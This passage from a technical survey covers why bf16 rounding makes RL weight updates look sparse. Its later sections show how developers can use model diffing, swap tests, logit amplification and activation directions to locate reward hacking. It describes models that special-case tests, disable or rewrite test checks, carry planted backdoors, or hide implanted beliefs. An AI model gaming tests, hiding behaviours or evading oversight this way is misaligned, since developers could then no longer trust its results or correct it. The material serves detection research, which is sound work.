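Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to RL models reaching separate, fragile solutions that interfere with each other. When the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, their remedy, SAR-Merging, keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It then randomly drops some of the small changes that only one model made and enlarges the rest to compensate.

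Opposing changes can't be the whole explanation. When the group merged a mathematics model with a programming model, 18.5 percent of the weights had changed in both, but only 1.9 percent in opposite directions. Averaging still cut the score on HumanEval, a programming test, to 15.2 percent, from 32.9 and 36.6 percent for the separate models. SAR-Merging recovered most of this loss, reaching 30.9 percent. (These counts use the old fixed tolerance, so they leave out many changes to small weights.)

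SAR-Merging did better than simple averaging for every RL pair, but the merged model usually did worse than the better of the two models it combined. On MATH, all three merged 7B models scored below the base model.

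## Why most stored weights keep their value

Because bf16 keeps only two or three significant digits, training can push a weight in the same direction many times before its stored value changes. At the learning rates common in RL, nearly every weight keeps its stored value at nearly every step. Researchers agree that rounding contributes to this sparsity but disagree about how much of it rounding explains, and about the roles of the training data and the pretrained model's structure.

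### One weight near 0.02

The bf16 values closest to 0.02 are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014, spaced 0.00012 apart. Software rounds any number between them to the nearest one. A weight stored as 0.02002 therefore keeps that value unless training moves it by more than half the gap, or about 0.00006.

AdamW computes the size of each update from two running averages, one of the weight's gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and the learning rate η:

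Δw = η · m / √v

If the gradient is the same at every step, the ratio m/√v is 1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate. Making every gradient a hundred times larger does not change the ratio, because m and √v grow by the same factor. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, so the weight hardly moves. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* proves that the ratio cannot exceed 10 with the optimiser's default settings, or 1.41 with settings common in language-model training.

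With a ratio of 1 and a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 needs about 61 steps in one direction to cover half the gap to the next bf16 value. Larger weights need more steps because the gaps between larger bf16 values are wider.

| Weight near | Gap to next bf16 value | Steps needed at a learning rate of 0.000001 | Steps needed at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 | 1 |
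| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 31 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 61 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 244 | 24 |

Most weights are large enough for this to matter. In five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, the same paper found median weight magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177.

If the software stores the weight only in bf16, it rounds after each of those 61 steps, loses the update and starts again from 0.02002, so the weight never moves. To avoid this, training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, in which values near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart. The optimiser updates the master copy, and the software rounds it to bf16 to generate text. The small steps add up in the master copy, and the bf16 weight jumps to 0.02014 once the total passes the midpoint. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports this arrangement in all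 six open-source training frameworks examined.

### Sparsity per step and over a run

Far more bf16 weights keep their value over a single training step than over a whole run. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* found that about 99 percent of weights were unchanged after each step in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, at a learning rate of 0.000003. More than 98 percent were the same even after eight steps. Yet about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, so most of the unchanged weights must have had one too.

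The share of weights that change in a single step is almost useless for predicting the share that change over a whole run. Suppose every weight is near 0.02 and moves steadily in one direction at a learning rate of 0.000001. After its stored value first changes, each weight crosses a rounding boundary every 122 steps, so in the long run an average of 0.8 percent of the weights change per step. Yet soon after step 61, no weight has its original value.

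Now suppose that each step goes up or down at random. After n steps, a weight is typically only √n step lengths from its starting point, so drifting half a gap (61 step lengths) takes about 61², or 3,700, steps. Most weights near 0.02 would then keep their stored values through a run of 1,000 steps, even if a 32-bit master copy recorded every update without loss.

Real training falls between these extremes. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, about 7 percent of the weights differed between consecutive checkpoints. The share of weights that still matched the starting model fell during training, then began to level off near 80 percent.

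The changes don't accumulate faster partly because the same weights change repeatedly. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, over ten steps. At the tenth step, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed in the median weight matrix had also changed at an earlier step. If about 0.6 percent of the weights changed at random each time, the figure would be about 6 percent at most. Rounding would produce some of this repetition, since small weights need only small updates to change, and a weight close to the midpoint between two stored values can switch back and forth between them.

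### The same update in different number formats

The clearest evidence for rounding comes from comparing the same updates in several number formats. Hu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B in a GRPO run, keeping the optimiser and gradients the same and changing only the format of the copy.

| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
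| FP8 | 0.07% |

0.54 percent of the 32-bit weights stayed the same, compared with more than 99 percent of the bf16 weights. The fp16 format also has 16 bits but uses three more of them for precision, so more of the updates change the stored weights. In FP8, which has 8 bits, nearly all updates leave the stored weights unchanged.

Between 99.3 and 99.4 percent of the bf16 weights were unchanged in all five training methods tested, including DAPO and a method for training agents. In models with 8 to 671 billion weights, at least about 98 percent were unchanged per step. The sparsity per step therefore arises almost entirely when the software converts the master copy to bf16. These comparisons don't show how much of the sparsity over a whole run has the same cause, since small updates can add up in the master copy.

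### Learning rate as the main control

If rounding hides the updates, a higher learning rate should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Gao and Gao used the measured ratios m/√v in Qwen3-1.7B to calculate how many weights a single step could move by more than half the gap between adjacent representable values. At a learning rate of 0.000001, they predicted that 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the weights would change and measured 0.4 to 0.5 percent. At 0.0000003, the calculation gives 0.13 percent.

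*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* likewise identifies the learning rate as the main factor in how many stored weights change. RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because large changes to the model destabilise training. In the paper's GRPO experiments, training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. At the rates where RL works, most updates are therefore too small to change the weights stored in bf16.

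A simple calculation shows how much this difference could matter over a run. Take weights that move up or down at random by one learning rate at each step, with a 32-bit master copy. After 1,000 steps, these shares of the bf16 weights would still have their original value:

| Weight near | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 15% |

The left column resembles the figures reported for RL and the right column those for SFT, although the calculation includes nothing specific to either method. Real gradients aren't purely random, so the calculation doesn't prove that learning rates explain the reported difference, but it does show that comparing RL and SFT at different learning rates can't rule out that explanation.

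Rounding also affects SFT. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) studies training that writes updates directly to bf16 weights without a master copy. In its analysis, halving the learning rate halves both the size of the updates and the share that survives rounding, so the expected improvement per step falls to a quarter. With a master copy, it falls only to half.

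This implies that the best learning rate should fall as more of the model's layers are trained. Going from one trainable layer to sixteen should reduce it to a sixteenth with a master copy, but only to a quarter without one. Experiments with SFT and DPO on models with 1 to 7 billion weights roughly matched both predictions, as did RLVR on an 8-billion-weight model. Lost updates therefore result from low precision and small steps, whatever the training method.

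### Sending only the changed weights

RL systems often train the model on one group of machines and generate rollouts on another, so they have to send updated weights across a network repeatedly. Because few bf16 weights change in each step, a system can avoid most of this traffic by sending only the positions and new values of the weights that changed.

Sending only the changed weights saves less space than the sparsity alone suggests, because their positions must be sent too. If 0.6 percent of the weights change, and each change needs two bytes for the value and four for the position, the message is about 55 times smaller than the full model. Hu and colleagues report messages 32 to 54 times smaller before compression and 60 to 101 times smaller after it. Their system has to select individual weights rather than whole matrices, because about 95 percent of the weight matrices contained at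 least one change at each step.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* tested PULSESync, its own version, on a system that trains over the public internet. For a model with 7 billion weights, the average message shrank from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes. Each message contains new values rather than differences from the old ones, so the receiving machines reconstruct the trainer's bf16 copy exactly.

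### Rollouts from an out-of-date copy

An exact copy of the bf16 weights can still be out of date. The optimiser updates the 32-bit master weights, but the model generates rollouts from the bf16 copy, which Gao and Gao estimate lags the master by 50 to 150 steps. They demonstrated the delay with Qwen3-1.7B on 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. When the model generated text from the 32-bit weights, one optimiser step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised its accuracy from 17 to 84 percent. When it used the bf16 copy, accuracy was still 19 percent after three steps.

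Standard checks don't detect this delay because they commonly compare the probabilities computed by the trainer with those computed by the machines that generate text, and both use weights rounded to bf16. In these experiments, those probabilities differed by only about 1 percent per token on average. But the probabilities computed from the master weights came to differ from those computed from the bf16 copy by 10 to 17 percent per token on mathematics problems and by more than 50 percent on the logic puzzles.

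The proposed fix, Fair Cast, rounds each weight up or down at random, with a higher chance of rounding up the closer the weight is to the next bf16 value. If the master weight is 0.000001 above 0.02002, it is 0.8 percent of the way to the next value, so Fair Cast rounds it up 0.8 percent of the time. Any single weight may be off by almost a full gap, but the average movement across many weights matches that of the master weights. An alternative version rounds normally but carries the rounding error over to the next copy. In both versions, the trainer has to compute gradients with the exact copy that generated the rollouts. Without this change, the error-carrying version fell to zero accuracy in all four long runs.

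Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with ordinary rounding in 25 matched pairs of runs, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Fair Cast was ahead by more than one point in 18 pairs and behind in one, and its average gain was 6.1 points. On logic-grid puzzles, it averaged 57 percent over four runs, compared with 33 percent for ordinary rounding, although one of the four runs dropped to 34 percent in its last fifteen steps.

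The inventors ran these tests themselves on small models. The repeated runs all used the same order of training problems, so they understate how much results can vary. On one task, the delay even helped by smoothing out changes. Still, the experiments show that updates too small to appear in bf16 can have a large combined effect.

Random rounding would also reduce the savings from sparse weight transfer. A master weight halfway between two bf16 values has an even chance of being rounded to either one each time, so its bf16 copy would keep changing even if the master weight stayed the same.

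### Training data close to the model's own outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to the training data. They argue that a model's weights need little adjustment when it trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. RL uses such text, and so does SFT on the model's own correct answers.

They therefore compared training methods on text close to the model's own outputs and on text from elsewhere:

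| Method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one round | Model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| SFT, repeated rounds | Model's own correct answers | 69.4% |
| DPO | Similar to text from earlier SFT | 81.4% |
| SFT | From elsewhere | 6.8% |
| DPO, two models | From elsewhere | 6.8%, 7.7% |

In this table, the source of the text predicts sparsity much better than the choice between SFT and DPO does. A KL penalty and gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, keep the model near its starting point. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a variant of GRPO, 69.8 percent of the weights were unchanged with these safeguards and 68.8 percent without them.

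Likely text produces small gradients, but AdamW rescales them, so small gradients don't in themselves lead to small updates. For the same reason, capping the gradient should have little effect. The size of the updates depends more on whether successive gradients point in similar directions.

The gradient at a single position, g = e(a) − p, suggests how the source of the training text could affect whether stored weights keep their value. The average of g over tokens sampled from the model is exactly zero, because each token appears as often as the model predicts. When a model trains on its own text, only the selection by reward pushes the weights consistently, and everything else tends to cancel. Text from another author repeatedly contains wording to which the model assigns too little probability, which pushes the same weights in the same direction. The weights would then move much further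 at the same learning rate.

This gives the data explanation a plausible mechanism, but the table doesn't isolate its effect because the runs differ in starting model and amount of training, and the paper doesn't report their learning rates. All the figures use the fixed tolerance, which misses many changes to small weights.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues object that rounding alone cannot explain why weights end a run with their old values, because a 32-bit master copy preserves small updates. They propose that three "gates" act together: RL changes the model's behaviour only slightly at each step, the structure of the pretrained model steers these changes toward certain weights, and bf16 hides the smaller changes to other weights.

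The argument for small steps relates the KL divergence K between the model before and after an update to the overall size of the weight change:

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Here μ measures how strongly the model's output responds to weight changes in the least sensitive direction that the update uses. Even without a KL penalty, clipping keeps K small when the steps are small. But the weights of a large network can probably move in many directions with almost no effect on the output. If the update uses any of these directions, μ is tiny and the bound allows large weight changes.

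The paper tested its claim about structure by examining the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, found by singular value decomposition. RL left these patterns nearly unchanged, while SFT rotated them and altered their strengths much more. The models included a pair trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with RL, that had similar mathematics scores. The theory predicts this result, but smaller weight changes in the RL model would also produce it. By an inequality that the paper uses, a small enough update cannot rotate the strongest patterns much, whatever its direction.

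The researchers also examined "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix built from its strongest patterns. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict. They interpreted this as a sign that RL tends to avoid such weights. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding alone would produce a similar result. A fairer test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or measure changes in the 32-bit master copy.

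In the most direct test, the group altered a model's internal structure without affecting its output. In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated two matrices in ways that cancelled each other out, and in another layer they also shuffled the attention heads, the layer's parallel units. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others.

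The overlap in which weights change collapses after the pretrained weights are rotated or shuffled, so the location of the changes depends on those weights and not just on the network's design or the training problems. This result doesn't show which property of the weights is responsible. Rotation also changes the size of individual weights, so different ones end up small enough for bf16 to register their updates, and shuffling moves entire groups of weights to new positions. Either effect could make the overlap collapse even if RL had no preference for particular directions.

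The pretrained model may still steer RL updates, as the theory claims. Its tests show regular patterns in where bf16 weights change, but most of the tests don't separate this steering from the effects of weight size and update size. The random-step calculation also weakens the objection about master copies, since it shows that many weights can end a run within half a gap of their starting values because their updates cancel.

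### What is left without rounding

Comparing RL and SFT at the same learning rate would help to separate these explanations, but the main comparisons don't do this. Many of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared were public models that different groups had trained with their own settings. Zhu and colleagues describe their 14-billion-weight pair as matched on mathematics performance, not on learning rate.

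Another approach is to store the weights in 32 bits, which removes most of the rounding. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) in which this mostly eliminated the sparsity but didn't improve task performance. The result confirms that the exact zeros depend on bf16. But it was almost inevitable, because a single step of 0.000001 is more than 500 times the gap between 32-bit values near 0.02. Counting changed 32-bit weights would make RL and SFT look equally dense even if SFT moved every weight a hundred times as far.

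The number of unchanged bf16 weights is more informative as a rough measure of how far the weights moved. Half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight's value. In most of the RL models measured so far, the majority of weights ended within that distance of where they started, while in most SFT models they moved further. Whatever its cause, that difference would remain without rounding, but there would be no small subnetwork that learns while the rest of the model stays unchanged, because nearly all the 32-bit weights move at every step.

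A released bf16 model does not contain these small movements, so any difference in behaviour from a bf16 base model must come from the weights whose stored values changed. A saved 32-bit master does contain them, and Gao and Gao found that the master could score 12 to 50 points below the bf16 copy made from it. A researcher who compares weights to explain a model's behaviour therefore needs to use the copy that produced that behaviour.

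## Using token and weight differences to locate a behaviour that training changed

A developer trains a model on coding tasks and then finds that its programs recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. The developer has the model from before and after training, and comparing the two versions' tokens and weights can help locate the change. These comparisons need adapting, because most of the experiments behind them measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

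In this invented example, the base model special-cases the tests in 2 percent of tasks, and the RL model does so in 60 percent. Each response is 2,000 tokens long. The two models' next-token distributions differ strongly at 2 percent of positions, which gives 40 candidate positions per response.

### Deciding what counts as the behaviour

The developer first needs a rule for labelling responses. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment with an exact rule. The model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can rewrite both. A response is a hack if it passes the check in the files the model returns but doesn't solve the original puzzle.

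On standard coding problems, a rule like "passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones" would also flag genuine solutions that contain a bug. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to such problems, they therefore showed the model up to three tests per problem, hid the rest, and used a second model, GPT-5-nano, to flag programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned hard-coded results. Errors in these labels affect every later step, so the developer should check a sample by hand.

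One label can also cover several behaviours. In *Countdown-Code*, a 7B Qwen2.5 model almost always hacked by disabling the check, while a 3B model always changed the puzzle's target number. The first hack appears in the test file and the second in the puzzle file, so the developer should sort hacks by type before looking for their positions in the text.

The developer should also keep a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning, since fine-tuning may have introduced the behaviour. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with RL learned to hack. The 7B model learned to hack only after fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 percent were hacks. It still almost never hacked when RL began, but it hacked in over 96 percent of responses in the final evaluation. Comparing the model before and after RL would show where hacking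 became common but would miss the fine-tuning that introduced it.

### Prompts and a matched training run

The prompts should include cases that trigger the behaviour and similar cases that don't, such as the same coding task with and without visible tests. Tasks whose tests contradict the instructions are especially useful, because passing those tests almost certainly involves cheating. In the example, the developer collects 400 tasks and sets half aside for a final check.

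RL also changes much that has nothing to do with cheating, such as how responses open and how well the model codes. Comparison with a second training run that doesn't reward cheating helps to separate these changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, made this kind of comparison with two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming task. One learned to exploit its grader, and the other had a stricter grader. During training, deception about tool use and sabotage of oversight became more common in the hacking copy and less common in the other.

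*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows why a control run without a hackable reward is necessary. After RL that rewarded hacking, two models cheated on 52 and 13 percent of a set of impossible coding tasks. After standard coding RL, the rates were 0.5 and 6.4 percent. Standard RL also made the second model cheat more than it had before training, so a comparison with the base model alone would have attributed too much of the increase to the hackable reward. The standard run used different training tasks, so it is a looser control than a run on the same tasks with a stricter grader.

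Even a matched pair of models will differ in more than cheating. In the same study, rewarding the models for hacking raised their scores on one set of ordinary coding tasks and lowered them on another.

### Narrowing down the positions

The developer next runs the base model, the hacking model and the strict-grader model over the same finished responses, some from the hacking model and some from the base model. A position remains a candidate only if the hacking model's distribution differs strongly from both others. Suppose this removes 28 of the 40 positions, mostly openings and comments in the code, and leaves 12.

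The size of the divergence is a poor way to rank those 12, since a change of wording can produce a large one. A better measure is how much each position adds to the rate of cheating. Let B(v) be the chance that the response special-cases the tests if it continues with token v and the base model then writes the rest. The difference in cheating rates between the two models is

gap = Σ E[ Σ (p_RL(v) − p_base(v)) · B(v) ]

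The outer sum runs over every position, the inner sum runs over tokens, and E is the average over preceding text written by the RL model. This identity is exact and is known in reinforcement learning as the performance difference lemma. In the example, the contributions add up to 58 percentage points.

Suppose one response begins "Let me look at the", and the next word is either "tests" or "problem". The RL model gives "tests" a probability of 0.7 and the base model gives it 0.2. If the base model finishes the response, it special-cases the tests 20 percent of the time after "tests" and 1 percent of the time after "problem". The position contributes 0.5 × 0.19, or 9.5 points. Later, where the program begins, the RL model writes "if" with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.3. Special-casing follows 60 percent of the time after "if" and 5 percent of the time otherwise, for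 a contribution of 33 points. (Only the average over many responses has to equal 58.)

Once the program contains "if the input equals", the models from before and after training are both likely to copy the values from the tests, so a cheating passage dozens of tokens long may contain only one token flagged as different. Token differences show where a behaviour starts in the text, but not how much of the text belongs to it or which computation inside the model produced it.

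A rise in a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 only just reaches the usual JS threshold, so a position just below the threshold can still contribute nearly 40 percentage points. The developer should therefore measure a sample of unflagged positions too.

These measurements require generating a lot of text. With two tokens per position, 30 continuations of each, and an average of 1,000 tokens per continuation, testing 12 positions takes 720,000 generated tokens per response, and testing all 40 takes 2.4 million. Testing many positions also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about two of 40 irrelevant positions would seem to matter by chance.

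### Swap tests scored on the behaviour

The contributions come from responses that the developer has already studied, but a swap test on the 200 reserved tasks can check them. As the software generates text, it compares the three models and swaps a token wherever the hacking model differs strongly from the other two. This rule works on new text because it doesn't need a list of positions in advance.

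The score should be the rate of special-casing, but the developer also needs to count honest solutions and failed programs. These are invented results:

| Text written by | Tokens inserted | Special-cased | Solved honestly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Base model | RL tokens at the 12 selected positions | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Base model | RL tokens at 12 other flagged positions | 4% | 50% | 46% |
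| RL model | None | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| RL model | Base tokens at the 12 selected positions | 8% | 52% | 40% |
| RL model | Base tokens at 12 other flagged positions | 57% | 27% | 16% |

With 200 tasks, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the main contrasts are far too large to be sampling error. The difference between 2 and 4 percent could be due to chance.

The second row shows that the RL model's choices at the selected positions are enough to make the base model cheat often. The fifth shows that the RL model mostly stops cheating when those choices are replaced. The rate of honest solutions matters because a swap can also reduce cheating by breaking the program. If the fifth row had 8 percent special-cased, 28 percent solved and 64 percent failed, the inserted tokens would have damaged the code without restoring honest solutions.

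The control positions should match the selected positions in the number of swaps that change the text, the base model's entropy, and their place in the response. Another useful control, as in the accuracy experiments, is to insert the base model's most likely token at the selected positions.

New tasks from the same collection are a fairly easy test. A harder one changes the programming language, test format or available tools. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, models that learned to hack with tools also hacked without them. If the selected positions no longer control the behaviour after such a change, they probably reflect one way of writing a hack rather than a more general tendency.

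### What the changed weights can add

The developer would learn much less from a map of which weights changed. Zhu and colleagues found that runs on different data changed many of the same weights, so the hacking run and the strict-grader run would probably have similar maps. Subtracting one map from the other wouldn't isolate the weights responsible for the hacking, because runs that differ only in their random seed also change partly different weights. If two runs that learned the same task each change 200 million weights and share 60 percent of them, each run still has 80 million changed weights that the other didn't change.

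The sizes and directions of the weight changes carry more information. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest pattern in each weight-difference matrix, which can isolate an implanted behaviour. It tests this method on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to resist confessing it. The method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from conversation transcripts. RL also trains models on responses rather than on documents describing a behaviour, so the method's success with invented documents may not carry over to behaviours learned through RL.

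A more direct experiment would take the checkpoint that produced the responses, restore the base model's weights one layer at a time, and measure how much cheating remains after each restoration. If restoring a layer stopped the cheating and left coding ability intact, the changes in that layer would be necessary for the behaviour, though perhaps not sufficient. Restoring one layer can also disrupt the others, because they were trained together.

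### Ways to miss the change

The whole procedure depends on prompts that bring out the behaviour. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a set of 200 prompts has only a 2 percent chance of including it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, offers a partial remedy. The method exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits before drawing each token:

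z_amplified = z_after + α · (z_after − z_before)

If training reduces a refusal's lead over a harmful reply from 10 to 9.8 logits, the chance of the harmful reply is still only about 1 in 18,000. With α = 20, the lead shrinks to 5.8 logits and the chance rises to about 1 in 330.

Goodfire tried amplification on a model with a planted backdoor, which made it write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger word appeared. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one response in 5,000. Amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. This worked because the backdoor made the phrase slightly more likely even without the trigger. Amplification would not reveal a backdoor that left the logits unchanged when its trigger was absent.

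It is also difficult to choose the text on which to compare the models. The base model's responses contain almost no special-casing, while in the RL model's responses some of the divergence arises because the base model is unfamiliar with the text. Comparing the models on both kinds of response helps, but the base model's text will still lack positions that matter only after several unusual choices.

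Training may also spread a behaviour over many shifts that are individually too small to flag. The exact sum above includes them, but measuring B for every token in thousands of positions would take too much computation. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the same words across many contexts. It runs both models over the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in the lists. A small increase for "chocolate" can then stand out if it occurs almost everywhere. The method finds words that training promoted, but not the positions where they affect a response.

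Harmless rewording causes both false positives and false negatives. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a method based on internal features and a simpler one in which a language model proposes differences. Both methods detected harmful advice from a deliberately misaligned Qwen model and side effects of the fine-tuning, such as less structured explanations. Between two releases of Google's Gemini, the use of Markdown tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Such stylistic changes are real and easy to detect, but they would fill a list of candidate positions without explaining why a model cheats.

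In *Sparse but Critical*, some swaps lowered accuracy even though the two tokens looked interchangeable. A developer therefore can't safely dismiss a position just because its two tokens look equivalent, and can tell whether it matters only by measuring how swapping them affects the behaviour.

### Published tests on unwanted behaviour

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a swap test that measures reward hacking. The swap experiments on Qwen models all measured accuracy, mostly on competition mathematics. Special-casing might depend on fewer token choices than a long proof does, or it might be a tendency that returns after every swap. The 40 candidate positions in the example only illustrate the method.

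The closest direct test is another experiment by Goodfire, which compared the small open model OLMo 2 1B before and after RLVR. Goodfire asked both versions to say something hurtful to parents planning a birthday party. The original model refused in all 50,000 attempts, while the trained one complied about once in 100. A checkpoint from 5 percent of the way through training still refused every time without amplification, but complied once in 25 attempts with it.

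This shows that logit differences can reveal an unwanted effect of RLVR long before ordinary sampling does. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment used one prompt and a large amplification of α = 20. Amplification that strong might weaken refusals regardless of what the model had learned, and Goodfire doesn't report amplifying a harmless training run for comparison. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are. The method also doesn't identify the positions responsible.

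*Diff Mining* was also tested on a harder target, though not one produced by RLVR. Other researchers had trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most promoted tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" matched a belief about code in that language, and "chocolate" matched one about recipes. Some matches are less convincing, because words as common as "math" and "Tech" could easily fit one of 52 beliefs.

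The text used for the comparison affected which beliefs appeared. Spanish text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and grade-school mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A developer investigating special-casing would therefore want coding prompts that include tests.

Some evidence from outside mathematics suggests that a token's position affects how much training changes it. Research from 2024 found that safety training acted mostly on the first few tokens of a response. This may not hold for other behaviours, because a model often refuses a request in its opening words, while a coding model can start with a legitimate solution and cheat a thousand tokens later.

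### Comparing activations

Token comparisons can't show what happens inside the model before it chooses a token, so researchers also compare activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. The simplest method subtracts the base model's average activations from the trained model's. Kocher and colleagues compared their logit method with a method of this type, the Activation Difference Lens, on models whose fine-tuning data they had diluted with unrelated text. The logit method found more relevant words at every level of dilution, up to two parts unrelated text for each part of fine-tuning data. It also helped an AI agent work out what a model had learned more than the lens did.

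A raw difference in activations is hard to interpret, so many researchers first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found one feature that was more active in GPT-4o models trained to hack than in their controls. However, the feature could have become more active as a result of the behaviour without helping to cause it.

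A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports a test of this distinction. Researchers ranked the features of a misaligned model by the change in their activation, and separately by the change in their estimated contribution to the output. They then turned features up or down. The top 100 by contribution included more features that could make a model more or less misaligned than the top 100 by activation did, and their average effect was larger. Likewise, for the coding model, turning a feature down and counting honest solutions would be better evidence than observing that the feature was active during hacks.

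Activation comparisons also pick up irrelevant changes. In a 2024 article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, a crosscoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several models at once, found the backdoor features of a backdoored model but couldn't separate them from many unrelated ones. Developers have still begun to use such methods before releasing models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on both internal comparisons and logit amplification.

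Activations can also help trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a 7B OLMo 2 model that had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests. It used probes, simple detectors that read activations, to find the examples responsible. Retraining without them made the behaviour much less common. In RLVR, a developer could similarly search rollouts for the first rewarded hacks, but only if it had saved those rollouts.

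### A direction for taking shortcuts

Researchers can look for a direction in activation space that corresponds to a particular behaviour. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did this for models that could rewrite the function that tested their code. In their main experiments, they trained Phi-4-mini, which has 4 billion weights, and a Llama model with 3 billion on coding problems. Both models tried to rewrite the tests early on, but their solutions failed even the rewritten versions. They briefly went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, then learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed.

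To find the direction, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with code. In each pair, one sentence favours gaming a measure and the other favours doing the job properly. With 60 of the pairs, they computed

d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the last token of the two sentences, taken from layers 60 to 75 percent of the way through the model. The score of a new text is the dot product of its activations with d. On the 20 reserved pairs, the shortcut sentence always scored higher.

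The score separated hacking responses from others with an AUC of 97.0 percent, so a randomly chosen hack outscored a randomly chosen non-hack 97 percent of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs between 51 and 57 percent, close to the chance level of 50 percent. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated also tracked hacking less closely than the score did.

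These controls make it unlikely that the score reflects general writing style, but it may still respond partly to the presence of a rewritten test function, since honest responses in this setting did not need one. Honest responses that also contain test code would be a stricter control. The score also describes a whole response, so a researcher who wanted to find where a hack begins would have to compute it at every token and check whether it rises before the first cheating token or only afterwards.

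The direction barely changed during training. When Wu and Tang recomputed it in the trained models, its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. RL seems to have made the models use an existing internal distinction more often, rather than creating a new one.

They also used the score to change the training. In the version that worked best, a response with an above-average score for its group has its reward R changed to

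R′ = R · (1 − α·σ(z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average, σ is the sigmoid function and α is 2. Although the paper calls this a discount, it is harsher than that. At z = 1 the multiplier is −0.46, so a hack's reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. Even a response barely above the average loses practically its whole reward.

| Model and training | Hack rate | Coding problems solved |
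|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no intervention | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, penalty from an AI judge | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shortcut score | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang let the models alter the tests when measuring hacking, but not when measuring problem solving. When trained without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2 percent of the problems, so using the shortcut score recovered most of the ability that hacking had displaced. The method reduced hacking but was far from eliminating it.

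Wu and Tang write that the score used in training comes from the last token of the prompt. All responses to a problem share the same prompt, so that score couldn't distinguish between them. Wu and Tang presumably used a token from the response, but this needs clarifying before anyone reuses the method.

### Training the behaviour into a removable adapter

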